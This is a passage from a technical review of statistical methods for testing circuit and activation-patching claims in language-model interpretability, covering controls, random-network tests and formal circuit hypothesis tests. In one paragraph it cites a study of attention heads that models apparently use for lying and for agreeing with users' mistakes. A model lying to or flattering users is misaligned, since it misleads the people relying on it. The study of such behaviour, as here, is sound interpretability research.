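Evenly splitting a fixed collection, such as Zhang and Nanda's 145 factual prompt pairs, leaves about 72 pairs for confirmation and makes the standard error 41% larger. Correcting for only eight heads partly compensates. Detecting an effect then takes 12.8 × CV² confirmation pairs, or 25.6 × CV² across both halves, compared with 19.5 × CV² when the researcher tests all 144 heads on the full sample. At a CV of 2, the split design needs 104 pairs and the full-sample test needs 79. Each important head must also rank among the top eight in the discovery half, which is less likely with half the prompts.

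*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (the 2025 study) used a different split.

One study tested each point in the brain on two non-overlapping halves of the data and counted the point only if p was below 0.05 in both. If the halves are independent, a point with no effect passes both tests 0.25% of the time, so a map of 180 cells would contain 0.45 false positives on average, instead of the nine expected from a single test. The chance of at least one would still be about 36% if the cells were independent. Passing both halves with 80% power takes about 20.6 × CV² prompt pairs in total with two-sided tests, slightly more than Bonferroni needs for 144 heads. Because both halves are used for selection, neither gives an unbiased estimate of the effect's size.

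## Comparing effects with random components and random networks

A confidence interval that excludes zero shows that a patch changed the output on average. Almost any interference with a network changes its output, so this result does little to explain why the patch had an effect. The patch may matter because it overwrote the original activation, because it brought over the general context of the donor prompt (the prompt that supplies the activation), or because it carried the particular information the researcher is looking for. To separate these explanations, the researcher can compare the patch's effect with that of a second patch that lacks this information but otherwise resembles the first.

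Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adds and subtracts clock times. Removing five attention heads damaged the model's answers to clock-time prompts far more than its answers to other kinds of prompts. Quirke then copied head activations from a donor prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer 3.4 times as likely. When both prompts asked for the same operation, so there was no change of operation to transfer, the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.338. These results don't support the claim that the heads carry an instruction to add. Quirke gives no intervals for the two increases, so the difference between them is uncertain.

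Four kinds of control are common, and they answer different questions.

| Control | What it shares with the real patch | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen components | Donor prompt and number of components | Would other components do as well? |
| Donor with irrelevant content | Components and positions | Does the effect depend on what the donor prompt contains? |
| Random vector in place of the activation | Components, positions and often the vector's length | Would any disturbance do? |
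| Same architecture with randomised weights | Prompts and the whole method | Would the method report this in a network that has learned nothing? |

It is also worth patching a prompt with its own activations. The effect should be zero, and anything else points to a bug.

### Random heads

The simplest control for a set of 13 heads is 13 randomly chosen heads. But heads differ in how strongly they write to the residual stream, so a circuit may have a larger effect than random heads only because its heads write more strongly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested this on heads that models seem to use both for lying and for agreeing with a user's mistakes. The study set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured the change in logit difference. It then did the same with two kinds of random heads, one matched only in number and the other also in write norm, the size of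 the weights with which a head writes its output.

| Model | Circuit heads | Random heads, same number | Random heads, same write norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.22 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +0.73 | +2.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In Mistral-7B, the circuit's effect is 45 times that of heads matched only in number, but just 1.5 times that of heads matched in write norm. Most of the circuit's apparent advantage in this model came from how strongly its heads write. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit's effect is more than six times that of the norm-matched heads.

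Selecting heads by their measured effects gives a circuit another unfair advantage over random heads. The heads that rank highest on a set of prompts tend to have overestimated effects on those prompts, while random heads do not. The comparison is fair if it uses new prompts or if the control goes through the same selection. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) takes the second approach. It replaces each head's activation with a random vector, ranks the heads by how well these patches happened to work, and then patches the highest-ranked heads simultaneously.

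### Donors with irrelevant content

Wessel used random heads and shuffled donors in the study of abstract patterns from the previous section. Gemma 2-2B completes a new case of the rule "the third word repeats the first" correctly 16.5% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. Wessel saved the activations of the circuit's heads on prompts with ten examples and copied them into prompts with one.

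The matched donor ended with the same example as the receiving prompt, so the two shared words as well as a rule. The shuffled donor followed the same rule with entirely different words. Wessel patched from the shuffled donor only into the induction heads, the stage of the circuit that determines how the pattern continues. The random-head control patched the same number of heads outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy over 200 prompts.

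| Model | No patch | Random heads | Induction heads, shuffled donor | Induction heads, matched donor | Whole circuit, matched donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 9.0% | 54.0% | 70.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% | 82.5% | 95.5% |

In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one, so the induction heads' contribution does not depend on the particular words. The shuffled donor produced only 69% of the matched donor's gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. Someone who tested only matched donors would have attributed the whole gain to the rule.

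Since the shuffled donor keeps the rule, patching from it can't show whether the heads carry the rule itself. To test that, Wessel patched prompts that contained no examples, using donors that followed either this rule or a second one, "the third word repeats the second". Gemma then followed the donor's rule in 56% and 72.5% of cases, respectively, up from 1% and 7.5%.

Patching random heads also changed accuracy, lowering Gemma's by 7.5 points and raising Llama's by 7. Measured against random heads, the whole circuit's gain in Llama is 28 points instead of 35. Wessel describes only one random selection of heads per comparison, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across selections.

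Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used prompts that redefine a word, as in "small means big", so that the familiar meaning competes with the new one. Copying activations at three words from a neutral version of the prompt restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for the new meaning. As a control, Wang took the activation at one of those words, the one that states the new meaning, from a different item. Recovery fell for every item tested. Wang reshuffled the items this way 50 times per model, and in all five models the matched patch restored more than the best reshuffling did. The mismatched patches still lowered the familiar answer's score, so a researcher who measured only that score would have seen an effect and missed the larger drop in the correct answer's score.

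Donor controls can also expose an error in the analysis. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) studied how numbers in a prompt affect a model's scores for different animals, by copying the internal state from a donor prompt into a recipient. Its first estimator failed when the researchers reassigned the donors at random, because the recipient's original score entered both sides of the comparison. Suppose the score after patching always equals the true donor's score. The researcher subtracts the recipient's original score from both the patched score and the donor's score, then fits a line. With the wrong donors the slope should be 0, but if all scores are independent and vary equally, it is 0.5, because the shared recipient score makes the two differences correlated. Collecting more prompts would only narrow the interval around 0.5. The study switched to a regression that includes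 the donor's and the recipient's scores as separate variables.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan for a difference between photographs and rest. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, where chance would produce about 8 hits, they found 16, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none remained, even at an error rate of 25%.

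Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. An uncorrected scan of its activations showed apparent responses to whether a review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also detected the sentiment.

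Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the chance findings in the salmon scan, but not the probe's success on a random network. The salmon's brain had no activity to find, whereas a network with random weights still transforms its input. Much of the information in the words survives the random layers, and a classifier can learn from it which words go with bad reviews. The probe's result is real, but it has nothing to do with the network's training. Patching has the same problem, since replacing an activation in a random network also changes its output.

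### A test against random networks

To test a finding against such networks, Méloux and colleagues propose a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a p-value from random simulations:

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute one number that measures how well its explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Randomise the network in a way that destroys what it learned but keeps its architecture, for example by drawing all its weights afresh.
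3. Run the whole method again on the randomised network and compute the same number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B randomised networks.
5. Count how many of them score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be one more draw from the same distribution. With B random scores there are B + 1 draws, so the trained network's score would be the highest with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. Without the added 1s, the p-value would sometimes be zero.

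With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test reaches the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. If one random network does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. By the same formula, Wang's 50 reshufflings give 1/51, or about 0.02, for each model. With only one random selection of heads, the p-value cannot be below 0.5.

A test with 20 random draws is valid but may miss a moderately strong finding. Suppose 3% of all possible random networks would score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 draws, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network scores higher than all of them, which happens in 54% of experiments. With 100 draws, the result is still significant if up to four score at least as high as the trained network, which happens in 82% of experiments. Correcting for several tests also requires more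 draws.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so it may well encode more information about sentiment than this test could detect. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

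The last probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Méloux and colleagues randomised only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after all the random blocks. It did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

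These are probing experiments, so they don't show how often patching results would fail the test. The p-value reflects variation between random networks, not between prompts, so a researcher still needs an interval over prompts before generalising to new prompts, even if the finding passes the test.

### What error bars cannot fix

Méloux and colleagues sort the ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong into four kinds:

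- Estimation error, because researchers test a finite number of prompts and interventions.
- Misspecification, when no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. An example is a search for a small circuit when the behaviour depends on most of the network.
- Non-identifiability, when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a researcher takes Quirke's 1.209 as proof that the heads carry addition.

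Confidence intervals describe only estimation error, and using more prompts reduces only that error. A larger sample measures the poor fit of a misspecified explanation more precisely but doesn't correct the explanation. If the experiment measures a different quantity from the one in the claim, a larger sample only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise.

Non-identifiability is the hardest of the four to notice. Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny model. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, and both together. When the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to 0, all three reproduce the output on every input, so each has 100% faithfulness with no sampling error, whatever the number of prompts. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out,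 since A alone and B alone are equally small.

A different intervention does separate them. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both parts. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying its value from a run on the other input, which is activation patching. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

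The average effect of one patch doesn't have this problem, because the component, the intervention and the population of prompts determine a single true value. It may still be unclear whether a head with a large effect is where the model does the computation, because another pathway could do it too.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state what behaviour and which inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Researchers should then report the remaining error, a measure of uncertainty, the random comparisons they ran and the limits of the claim. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

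### Is a random network too easy to beat?

Any trained model should beat a network with random weights, so passing this test may not mean much in activation patching. GPT-2 small with random weights would have no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so it would have no behaviour for a patch to restore. Nearly every head with a measurable effect in the trained model would therefore pass, including many that have little to do with the task.

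In the sentiment results, every trained layer beat random guessing, but none passed the comparison with random networks. A study that used guessing as its baseline would have reported a discovery in every layer. How hard the comparison is to pass depends on how much of the result the method can get from the input alone. Flexible methods that search for a match between a network and a proposed algorithm can get much of it that way. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that such methods can in general produce explanations even for random networks.

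Researchers can also make the comparison stricter by using a baseline that keeps more of what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues suggest reinitialising only some of the network's blocks, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Comparing the final model with that checkpoint tests whether the effect appeared late in training. Some of these comparisons take little compute because they require no retraining and can reuse saved activations.

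Random heads with a similar write norm and donors with irrelevant content are usually stricter tests of a claim about particular heads than random weights, because they keep the trained network and remove only what the claim is about. Random weights are more useful for checking a method that searches a whole network for a circuit. If the method finds an equally good circuit in an untrained network, it gives no evidence about what the trained network has learned.

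## Formal tests of circuit claims

The controls in the previous section test one patch or one set of heads at a time. Claims about a circuit are usually broader: the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the model can't do the task without it, and every edge in it is needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned these claims into five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work.

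Shi and colleagues run a circuit alone by patching every edge outside it, using activations from a corrupted prompt in most of their tasks. They knock a circuit out by patching its own edges and leaving the rest of the network, the complement, intact. They measure faithfulness as the squared gap between the circuit's score and the full model's score, averaged over the prompts, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

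| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Binomial, with a true share of 60% | Circuit and model perform differently |
| Independence | The complement's scores are independent of the model's scores | A measure of dependence (HSIC) | The same scores, shuffled between prompts | Relevant information remains outside the circuit |
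| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a random added edge, over 90% of the time | Share of random edges it beats | Edges added to the circuit at random | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits of a chosen size | The circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits |
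| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits from the complement or the whole model | The circuit matters more than at least 90% of random circuits |

A circuit passes equivalence, independence and minimality when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, but passes sufficiency and partial necessity when the test rejects it.

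### Equivalence and independence

The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equally good, each should score higher on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.1, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit's true share is between 40% and 60%. The p-value is the probability of a share at least as far from 50% as the observed one if the true share were 60%, the least favourable value in that range.

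Counting wins ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 logits too low on the other half would pass, while one that scores 0.001 too low on every prompt would fail. The formula also gives the wrong result for a perfect copy of the model. The copy never scores higher than the model, so its share of wins is zero, which counts as strong evidence against equivalence. Shi and colleagues had to drop the test for two circuits for this reason.

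The independence test checks whether the full model's score on a prompt is independent of the score of the complement, which is what remains after the circuit is knocked out. The two should be independent if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. The test measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when pairs of prompts with similar scores under the model also tend to have similar scores under the complement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, HSIC also detects curved relationships. The researcher shuffles the model's scores between prompts many times and recomputes HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose HSIC exceeds the original value. Shi and colleagues' p-value can be exactly zero because they leave out the added 1s that Méloux and colleagues use in their Monte Carlo test.

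A circuit can pass the independence test even if its complement can do the task. If the complement scored exactly 3 logits on every prompt, it would favour the right answer every time, but the circuit would still pass because a constant score is independent of the model's.

### Inflated circuits and the minimality test

To test whether an edge is necessary, Shi and colleagues remove it from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in the score. They then need to know how large a change an unnecessary edge would cause, but they don't know which edges are unnecessary. Their solution is to add some:

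1. Draw a random path through the network, from the input embeddings to the output, that contains at least one edge not already in the circuit. Adding it gives an inflated circuit.
2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it, and record how much the inflated circuit's score changes.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Count how many of these random edges caused a smaller change than the edge under test.
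5. Use a binomial test to decide whether the true share is below 90%. If it is, the edge is unnecessary.

The method adds a whole path because an edge added on its own would often carry only a corrupted value and change nothing. The method assumes that the added path doesn't matter. If the circuit lacks an important part of the mechanism, some random paths will include that part, and edges that matter will look weak in comparison.

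Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. They probably used so many because of the Bonferroni correction for testing every edge, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005 in a circuit of 1,000 edges. With only 100 random edges, an edge would count as unnecessary only if it beat at most 76 of them. The test would then miss an edge that beats 85% of all possible random edges about 99% of the time. With 10,000 random edges, the limit is about 8,880, and the test would almost always detect such an edge.

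The correction favours the circuit in this test, because a stricter threshold makes it harder to declare an edge unnecessary. The test of each edge is most lenient for large circuits.

The test also removes only one edge at a time, so it can miss edges that could be removed together. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a small example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit should output x₂, an input that is 0 or 1. It adds up three parts and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. One part copies x₂ and the other two copy another input, x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so every part looks necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single part.

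### Sufficiency: beating random circuits

The sufficiency test compares the candidate circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths between input and output until it has the chosen number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate.

If the candidate beats a random circuit exactly 90% of the time, the number it beats out of 100 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 90. It has a 5.8% chance of beating 95 or more and a 2.4% chance of beating 96 or more, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if the candidate beats at least 96. A circuit that beats 95% of all possible random circuits would pass only 44% of the time, while one that beats 97% would pass 82% of the time.

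The test's difficulty depends on the size of the random circuits, and it is easy when they are the same size as the candidate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits in four models for whether a noun refers to something alive. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness (here the share of the behaviour it reproduces), its faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than that of a circuit of randomly sampled edges. A random circuit that small reproduces almost none of the behaviour, so beating it is weak evidence that the candidate is the right one.

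Larger random circuits are harder to beat, because some of them contain the whole candidate. Shi and colleagues suggest lowering the share of random circuits that the candidate must beat to allow for this. If 20% of random circuits contain the candidate, for example, the candidate can't be expected to beat more than 80% of them.

Even a random circuit that includes most of the model's edges is unlikely to contain all of a large candidate circuit. If a random circuit kept each edge of the model independently with probability 0.9, it would contain every edge of a 10-edge candidate 35% of the time, but every edge of a 50-edge candidate only 0.5% of the time. A large candidate can therefore outperform random circuits almost as big as the model because nearly all of them are missing something important.

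The test also depends on faithfulness being a good measure of quality. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) built sets of equal-sized circuits by replacing parts of a reference circuit, and found that faithfulness sometimes ranked a circuit above another that performed better on held-out prompts. This happened even when the ranking and the held-out evaluation used the same patching method. A circuit could therefore beat 96 of 100 random circuits and still be a poor choice among stronger candidates.

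### Partial necessity

The independence test requires that nothing relevant remains after the circuit is knocked out. Partial necessity requires only that, at least 90% of the time, knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. The binomial calculation is the same as for sufficiency, so the candidate again has to beat 96 of 100 random circuits.

Shi and colleagues compare the candidate circuit with random circuits drawn either from its complement or from the whole model. Circuits from the complement share no edges with the candidate, so this comparison tests whether the candidate's edges matter more than the others. Circuits from the whole model may include some of the candidate's edges, which makes them harder to outperform.

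Necessity tests may not separate good circuits from bad ones. *Query Circuits* (2025), a study of circuits for single prompts, ran the complements of circuits found by several methods. The circuits differed in faithfulness, but all their complements reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Removing enough useful edges seems to break the behaviour even when those edges do not form a working circuit.

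### Results for six circuits

Two of the six circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x.

Researchers found the other four in trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a pattern from earlier in the text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

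| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass (identical by design) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass (identical by design) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
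| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The table above gives verdicts as passes and failures because the original table is easy to misread. A tick in the original must mean that the circuit passed, but the caption wrongly says that it means the test rejected the null hypothesis, which would be a failure on these three tests. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis, and the appendix says that keeping the null hypothesis counts as passing.

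The Docstring result for minimality can't be settled in the same way. The main text and the table say that the circuit passes, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the Docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. The main text adds that the random edges all have effects close to zero, which would let even a very weak edge pass. Both accounts suggest that some of the circuit's edges are unnecessary.

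HSIC values are hard to interpret on their own. The induction, IOI and Docstring circuits all have a value of 0.001 when rounded to three decimals, but the induction circuit passes the test and the other two fail. A significant result shows that some dependence remains but does not measure how much of the task the complement can still do.

In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. Their smaller size may explain part of this gap, since a small circuit is more likely to be contained in a random one. Shi and colleagues also estimated how often a random circuit contains the candidate circuit. If the candidate is the true mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about that often. The induction circuit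 came closer to this ideal than the Docstring circuit, though the two had similar curves in the sufficiency test.

All four circuits from trained models passed the partial necessity test against random circuits from the complement. Only the Docstring circuit failed the test against random circuits from the whole model.

To find out how many edges are unnecessary, Shi and colleagues removed them one after another, starting with those whose removal mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those of the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed edges, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely and removing them can help. The pruned circuits may do worse on new prompts because of selection bias.

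### An odd result from knocking out the whole model

When Shi and colleagues patched with activations from a corrupted prompt, knocking out only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero instead.

Knocking out only the circuit can do more damage than knocking out every edge, because damage is the squared gap between the full model's score and the score after the knock-out. Patching every edge with corrupted activations makes the model behave as though it had read the corrupted prompt. In IOI, that prompt contains other names, so the model should have little preference between "Mary" and "John". If the full model's score is 3.5 and the score after this knock-out is 0, the squared gap is 12.25. Knocking out only the circuit leaves the rest of the network running on the clean prompt. If the rest of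 the network pushes the score down to −0.5, the squared gap is 16.

These numbers are invented, and it isn't known why the remainder would favour the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge it, especially with corrupted prompts, because the damage is sensitive to peculiarities of the dataset. The finding that removing a circuit destroys the behaviour is therefore rather weak evidence on its own.

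### Who carries the burden of proof

The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is good, so a small sample helps it pass. This is the reverse of an ordinary drug trial, where the null hypothesis is that the drug doesn't work and a small trial will probably fail to show that it does.

The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, which is far from equivalent. At that rate, a circuit tested on 25 prompts would win on 6, giving a p-value of 0.07, and would pass. On 50 prompts it would win on 12, giving a p-value of 0.013, and would fail. Shi and colleagues note this weakness but did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit's pass on independence calls for particular caution because the dataset for that task has only 40 text sequences.

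A better equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the circuit and the model differ by at least some margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests, known as TOST:

1. Choose the largest difference that would still count as negligible, before looking at the data.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the negative margin.
3. Test the null hypothesis that it is at or above the positive margin.
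4. Declare the two equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins, much like the earlier check for negligible heads in a heatmap. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is on average 0.2 below the model's, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts, and the margin is 0.35, a tenth of the model's usual score on IOI. With 100 prompts, the 90% interval runs from −0.37 to −0.03, which crosses the margin, so the test does not establish equivalence. With 200 prompts, it runs from −0.32 to −0.08 and the circuit passes, although an ordinary test would show a significant difference from the model. In an equivalence test, more prompts make a circuit whose true difference is within the margins more likely to pass.

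Shi and colleagues test the share of wins. With a margin of 0.1, a circuit that truly wins half the time would need about 215 prompts for an 80% chance of passing this test, and no result could pass with fewer than about 70. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average difference, so a researcher who claims that the circuit matches the model on each prompt should instead show that the average absolute gap is small. This requires only an upper confidence limit.

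Other studies of language models have used TOST. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used it to compare two kinds of probe across 10 models, with a margin of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points, and followed the good practice of reporting other margins too, in this case 3 and 7 points.

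Few circuits would pass a test with a strict margin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. For most circuits, it is more useful to estimate the shortfall, with an interval, than to test whether a shortfall exists.

A study that rests on finding no difference can report how large a difference it would have detected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found no reliable evidence that circuits extracted from prompts with rare and common words do different computations. They calculated that their test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also ran the analysis on small transformers trained on a task with two rules, after confirming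 by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected this, so it can find a real difference.

### Certifying a circuit while the experiment runs

Asiaee also puts the burden of proof on the circuit. The method certifies a claim such as "the circuit recovers at least 80% of the behaviour" only when the lower end of the confidence interval for that share is above 80%. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and applies to scores between 0 and 1.

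Researchers often check the results after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when they look good. The intervals also allow for this. Ordinary intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, and with repeated checks the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is higher than 5%. Asiaee divides the 5% error over all possible sample sizes, assigning 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²) to sample size n. These shares add up to 5%, so the researcher can check after every prompt and stop at any time.

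If the observed recovery is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, a test with a sample size fixed in advance would need about 185 prompts. Allowing a check after every prompt raises this to about 890. Asiaee's second method adapts to the observed variation in the scores, and in the experiments it reduced the sampling needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30.

To keep scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee sets any recovery above 1 to exactly 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model counts as perfect on that prompt. A certificate holds only for the kind of intervention tested. In one family of tests, the researcher swaps each internal variable with a chosen probability. A certificate at a probability of 0.1 covers mild interference and doesn't carry over to 0.5.

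### What the random circuits leave out

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests correctly place the burden of proof on the circuit claim. But like the test against random networks, they treat the prompts as fixed, so their p-values account only for the uncertainty from drawing random circuits.

A different set of prompts would change the faithfulness of the candidate and of every random circuit. Suppose the candidate beats exactly 90% of random circuits on the full population of prompts, so it should pass only 2.4% of the time. Suppose also that the choice of prompts shifts its faithfulness relative to the random circuits, with a standard error of 0.3 times the standard deviation of the random circuits' faithfulness, and that all the distributions are normal. The candidate would then pass about 13% of the time. Averaging over the 100 comparisons does not reduce this error because they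 all share it.

Drawing more random circuits makes this worse. With 10,000 of them, the required share falls from 96% to about 90.5%, and the candidate would pass about 46% of the time. By drawing more circuits, a researcher can make the p-value as small as they like without adding prompts.

To check whether the result depends on the particular prompts, the researcher can save each circuit's squared gap on each prompt, resample the prompts as in the bootstrap, and recount how many random circuits the candidate beats in each resample. If the count stays above the threshold in nearly all resamples, it doesn't. This check takes little compute. Prompts that share a template should be resampled together. The equivalence and independence tests already use prompts as their sample, so they don't need this check, but they also assume that the prompts are independent.

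How researchers run the circuit can matter more than these statistical choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A p-value computed that way applies to a much larger circuit than the one shown in a diagram of the selected edges.

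### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an earlier attempt to replace ad hoc checks with one procedure. It tests hypotheses about what each component computes as well as which components matter. In its main example, a model reads three numbers and judges whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and everything else is irrelevant.

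If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one should work just as well on the other. The procedure makes every such replacement at once:

1. Pick a random input from the dataset as the reference.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input on which that part should have the same value as on the reference, and compute its activation from there.
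3. For each part the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use its activation on any random input.
4. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss (the model's error) with that of the original model.

Redwood Research expresses the result as a percentage, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when the model's answers are randomly matched with the wrong labels. A small model that checks whether parentheses balance kept 88% and 84% of its performance under two partial hypotheses. It kept 72% under the complete hypothesis, and that test combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simplest explanation kept 35%, and several refinements raised this to 86%.

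Causal scrubbing has no null hypothesis or p-value, so it gives no rule for when an explanation is good enough. Its strength is that it penalizes every wrong claim of irrelevance. A circuit hypothesis that names only the important edges is less demanding, because it doesn't specify what those edges carry.

Redwood Research lists two cases in which a false explanation can still score well. If an explanation leaves out parts that work against the right answer, it can overstate how well the rest explains the behaviour. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the procedure can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

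The team was more doubtful in later comments. One member, Buck Shlegeris, still thought the metric the most reasonable available, but wrote that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He added that few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. In another comment, a team member regretted having thought that the percentages were easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless lists causal scrubbing among the popular methods for checking circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) made a common compromise by replacing the activations outside its circuits with their averages, which is simpler, and named full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

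### Proofs over a whole region of inputs

All these tests evaluate a circuit on a sample. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and pass it to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. If the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the circuit is certified for that region.

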